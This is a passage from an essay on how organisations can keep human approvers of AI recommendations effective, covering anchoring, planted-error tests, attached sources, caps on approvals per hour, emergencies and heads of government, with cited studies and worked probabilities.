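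Arrangements that make people follow the AI have an advantage in this trial, because the AI alone scored higher on average than any group of doctors. The trial doesn't show which order is better when the AI is wrong. Doctors who judged first gave the AI their answers along with the case, and its analysis often repeated them, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen any answers. An approver who wants a second opinion should therefore not show the AI her own judgement.

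Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice could also lead a senior approver to rely on that advice too little instead of too much, because people who felt powerful tended to stick to estimates they had already made. An organisation could avoid this by using her written judgement to select cases for another look, without asking her to revise it.

Suppose the senior approver is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. They agree in 74% of cases, and their shared answer is right 97% of the time. In the other 26%, the AI is right only about 69% of the time, so neither answer is safe to accept and a third person should examine the case.

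This requires the approver to study every case from the beginning, which is reasonable for a scan but not for a risk assessment of several hundred pages. For a document that long, she could instead write down beforehand which findings would make her refuse approval. Nobody appears to have tested this shorter version.

### Planted errors

Because real threats are rare, airports test baggage screeners with fake ones. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of some passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Many countries require this, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Some of the added images look unrealistic, which can make the test less useful because screeners may learn to spot artificial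 images instead of weapons.

An organisation could add some wrong AI recommendations to an approver's queue, as long as it withdraws any she accepts before anyone acts on them. This would show whether she misses errors, which a clean record can't show. The organisation would also have to record how many correct recommendations she rejects, to distinguish how well she tells right recommendations from wrong ones from how readily she rejects recommendations in general.

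Measuring an approver's catch rate takes many planted errors. If an approver catches 60% of errors, a test with 20 planted errors will usually give a result between about 40% and 80%. With 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A claims reviewer could see 100 planted errors in a few weeks, but a chief executive who approves 50 recommendations a year, a tenth of them planted, would need twenty years to see that many.

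For a senior approver, a test outside ordinary work is more practical. She could spend a day reviewing 40 old recommendations, including some that turned out to have errors she doesn't know about. Because she knows it is a test, it would measure how well she can check recommendations, not how carefully she normally does. An organisation learns more if it can also test her during ordinary work. If she catches 80% of errors in the separate test but 40% in her daily work, she probably needs more time or fewer approvals, not more knowledge.

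Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An outdated record of a building tests whether the approver checks sources beyond the target list, whereas a misspelt name tests only whether she reads the list carefully. Feedback might improve her checking, but like the two-minute briefing on overconfidence, it could just make her more cautious. Somebody above her, such as the board, has to run the test, because few employees would want to tell a chief executive that she failed.

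### Sources and doubts that travel with the recommendation

To keep caveats from disappearing, an organisation can refuse to consider any recommendation that arrives without its sources, main assumptions and unresolved objections. Hill argues that an approver needs to know what the conclusion depends on, what remains uncertain and who can still intervene, but doesn't need to reconstruct how a model works. Hill suggests that if nobody can tell the approver these things, making the commitment smaller or easier to reverse may be better than adding paperwork.

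Approvers may not look at the sources even if they have them. In one experiment with a question-answering AI, people clicked on at least one of its cited sources only 22–28% of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could click to open two documents behind the verdict on screen, and they overwhelmingly rated this evidence the most useful information. They used it less when the AI also explained its verdict, and people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations instead. A polished summary could therefore make an approver less likely to read the documents attached to it.

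The form of the advice can also affect whether people follow a biased AI. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. A biased AI that recommended what to do made both groups more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased. Flags might also weaken the influence of good advice, so they suit decisions where the approver's own judgement is sound.

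Organisations could also ask the executive which of the recommendation's assumptions would change her decision if it were false. If she can't name one, she probably hasn't understood what the plan depends on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that making people examine an AI plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance without increasing their mental effort.

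These experiments did not involve senior approvers. Staff need time to prepare the attached sources and the approver needs time to read them, so a busy executive may ask for a shorter version.

### A cap on approvals per hour

If checking an assessment properly takes ten minutes, an organisation can limit each approver to six an hour. The cap removes an approver's reason to hurry, because she can't clear the queue faster by checking less. It also makes a shortage of approvers visible as a backlog, so managers have to find more approvers or accept delays. Assessments above the limit must wait or go to somebody else, not take effect by default.

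There seems to be no trial of such a cap. The case for it rests on experiments with deadlines, such as the luggage study by Rieger and colleagues. But the experimenters set the viewing times in those studies, whereas an approver under a cap might still sign after one minute and spend the other nine on email. A senior approver might also exempt herself from the cap, so someone else should control the queue.

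Organisations can reduce the backlog by giving less attention to cases that need it less. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, an AI decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, with the same rate of false alarms. It also reduced reading work by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

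The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the cases and how much from marking suspicious areas. Sorting is riskier when an AI ranks its own recommendations, because the approver will pay the least attention to the errors it is most confident about. Having a separate system do the ranking, or checking a random sample of the supposedly safe cases, would provide some protection.

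### An emergency with one qualified person

Suppose a doctor is alone at night in a small hospital when an AI recommends a drug for a patient who is getting worse. She has no colleague to act as a checker or second reviewer, and a cap on approvals doesn't help with a single urgent case.

She could call a specialist elsewhere, but waiting does some harm. In the example of the two reviewers, adding an independent reviewer who can reject an output reduces the total harm over 1,000 outputs from 490 to 331, or by about 0.16 per output, where 1 is the harm of one wrongful rejection. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the delay does less than about a sixth of the harm of a wrongful rejection. That threshold changes if a missed error would be fatal, or if this recommendation is more likely than usual to be wrong.

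Judging before seeing the AI's advice may also take too long. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on time-critical medical care, concludes from earlier research that showing the advice before the doctor decides may better balance speed and accuracy. It also notes that short diagnostic timeouts may help doctors avoid errors from rules of thumb. In a ten-second timeout, the doctor could say aloud what she thinks is wrong with the patient and what would make the drug dangerous.

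Most of the protection has to come from preparation. The hospital can test its night doctors with planted errors in drills, agree beforehand which drugs always require a call, and set up the AI to show the allergy record beside the dose. If a treatment can be given in stages, the doctor on duty can start with the stage that is easiest to reverse while waiting for the specialist.

### A head of government whom nobody can overrule

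A head of government may have plenty of time and advisers, but he can dismiss a checker who halts his decision. Nor will he be bound by a rule that lets either reviewer reject an output. His staff can still control the information that reaches him before he commits himself.

Senior approvers should collect each person's advice separately and in writing. Suppose five ministers speak in turn about an AI's recommendation. Each would catch 60% of errors alone, but after the first, each defers to earlier approvals 70% of the time. Together they catch about 82%, slightly less than two ministers who write their opinions independently. Five independent opinions would catch 99% of errors if the ministers' mistakes were unrelated, and fewer if they had all read the same briefing.

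Staff can also put the question to the AI without saying what the senior approver prefers, and attach the AI's sources and the ministers' objections to the page he signs. He can still sign without reading them. Planted errors would show whether he reads them, but only if he agrees to the test and lets somebody tell him the result.

A leader could also adopt a rule in advance that any irreversible action must wait for two written reviews. He could still break it, but only in front of people who knew he had made it. There is no experimental evidence on whether this would restrain a leader. An adversary who learned of the rule could exploit the delay, so the rule would need an exception for attacks already under way, and a leader who wanted to avoid the reviews could claim that exception.
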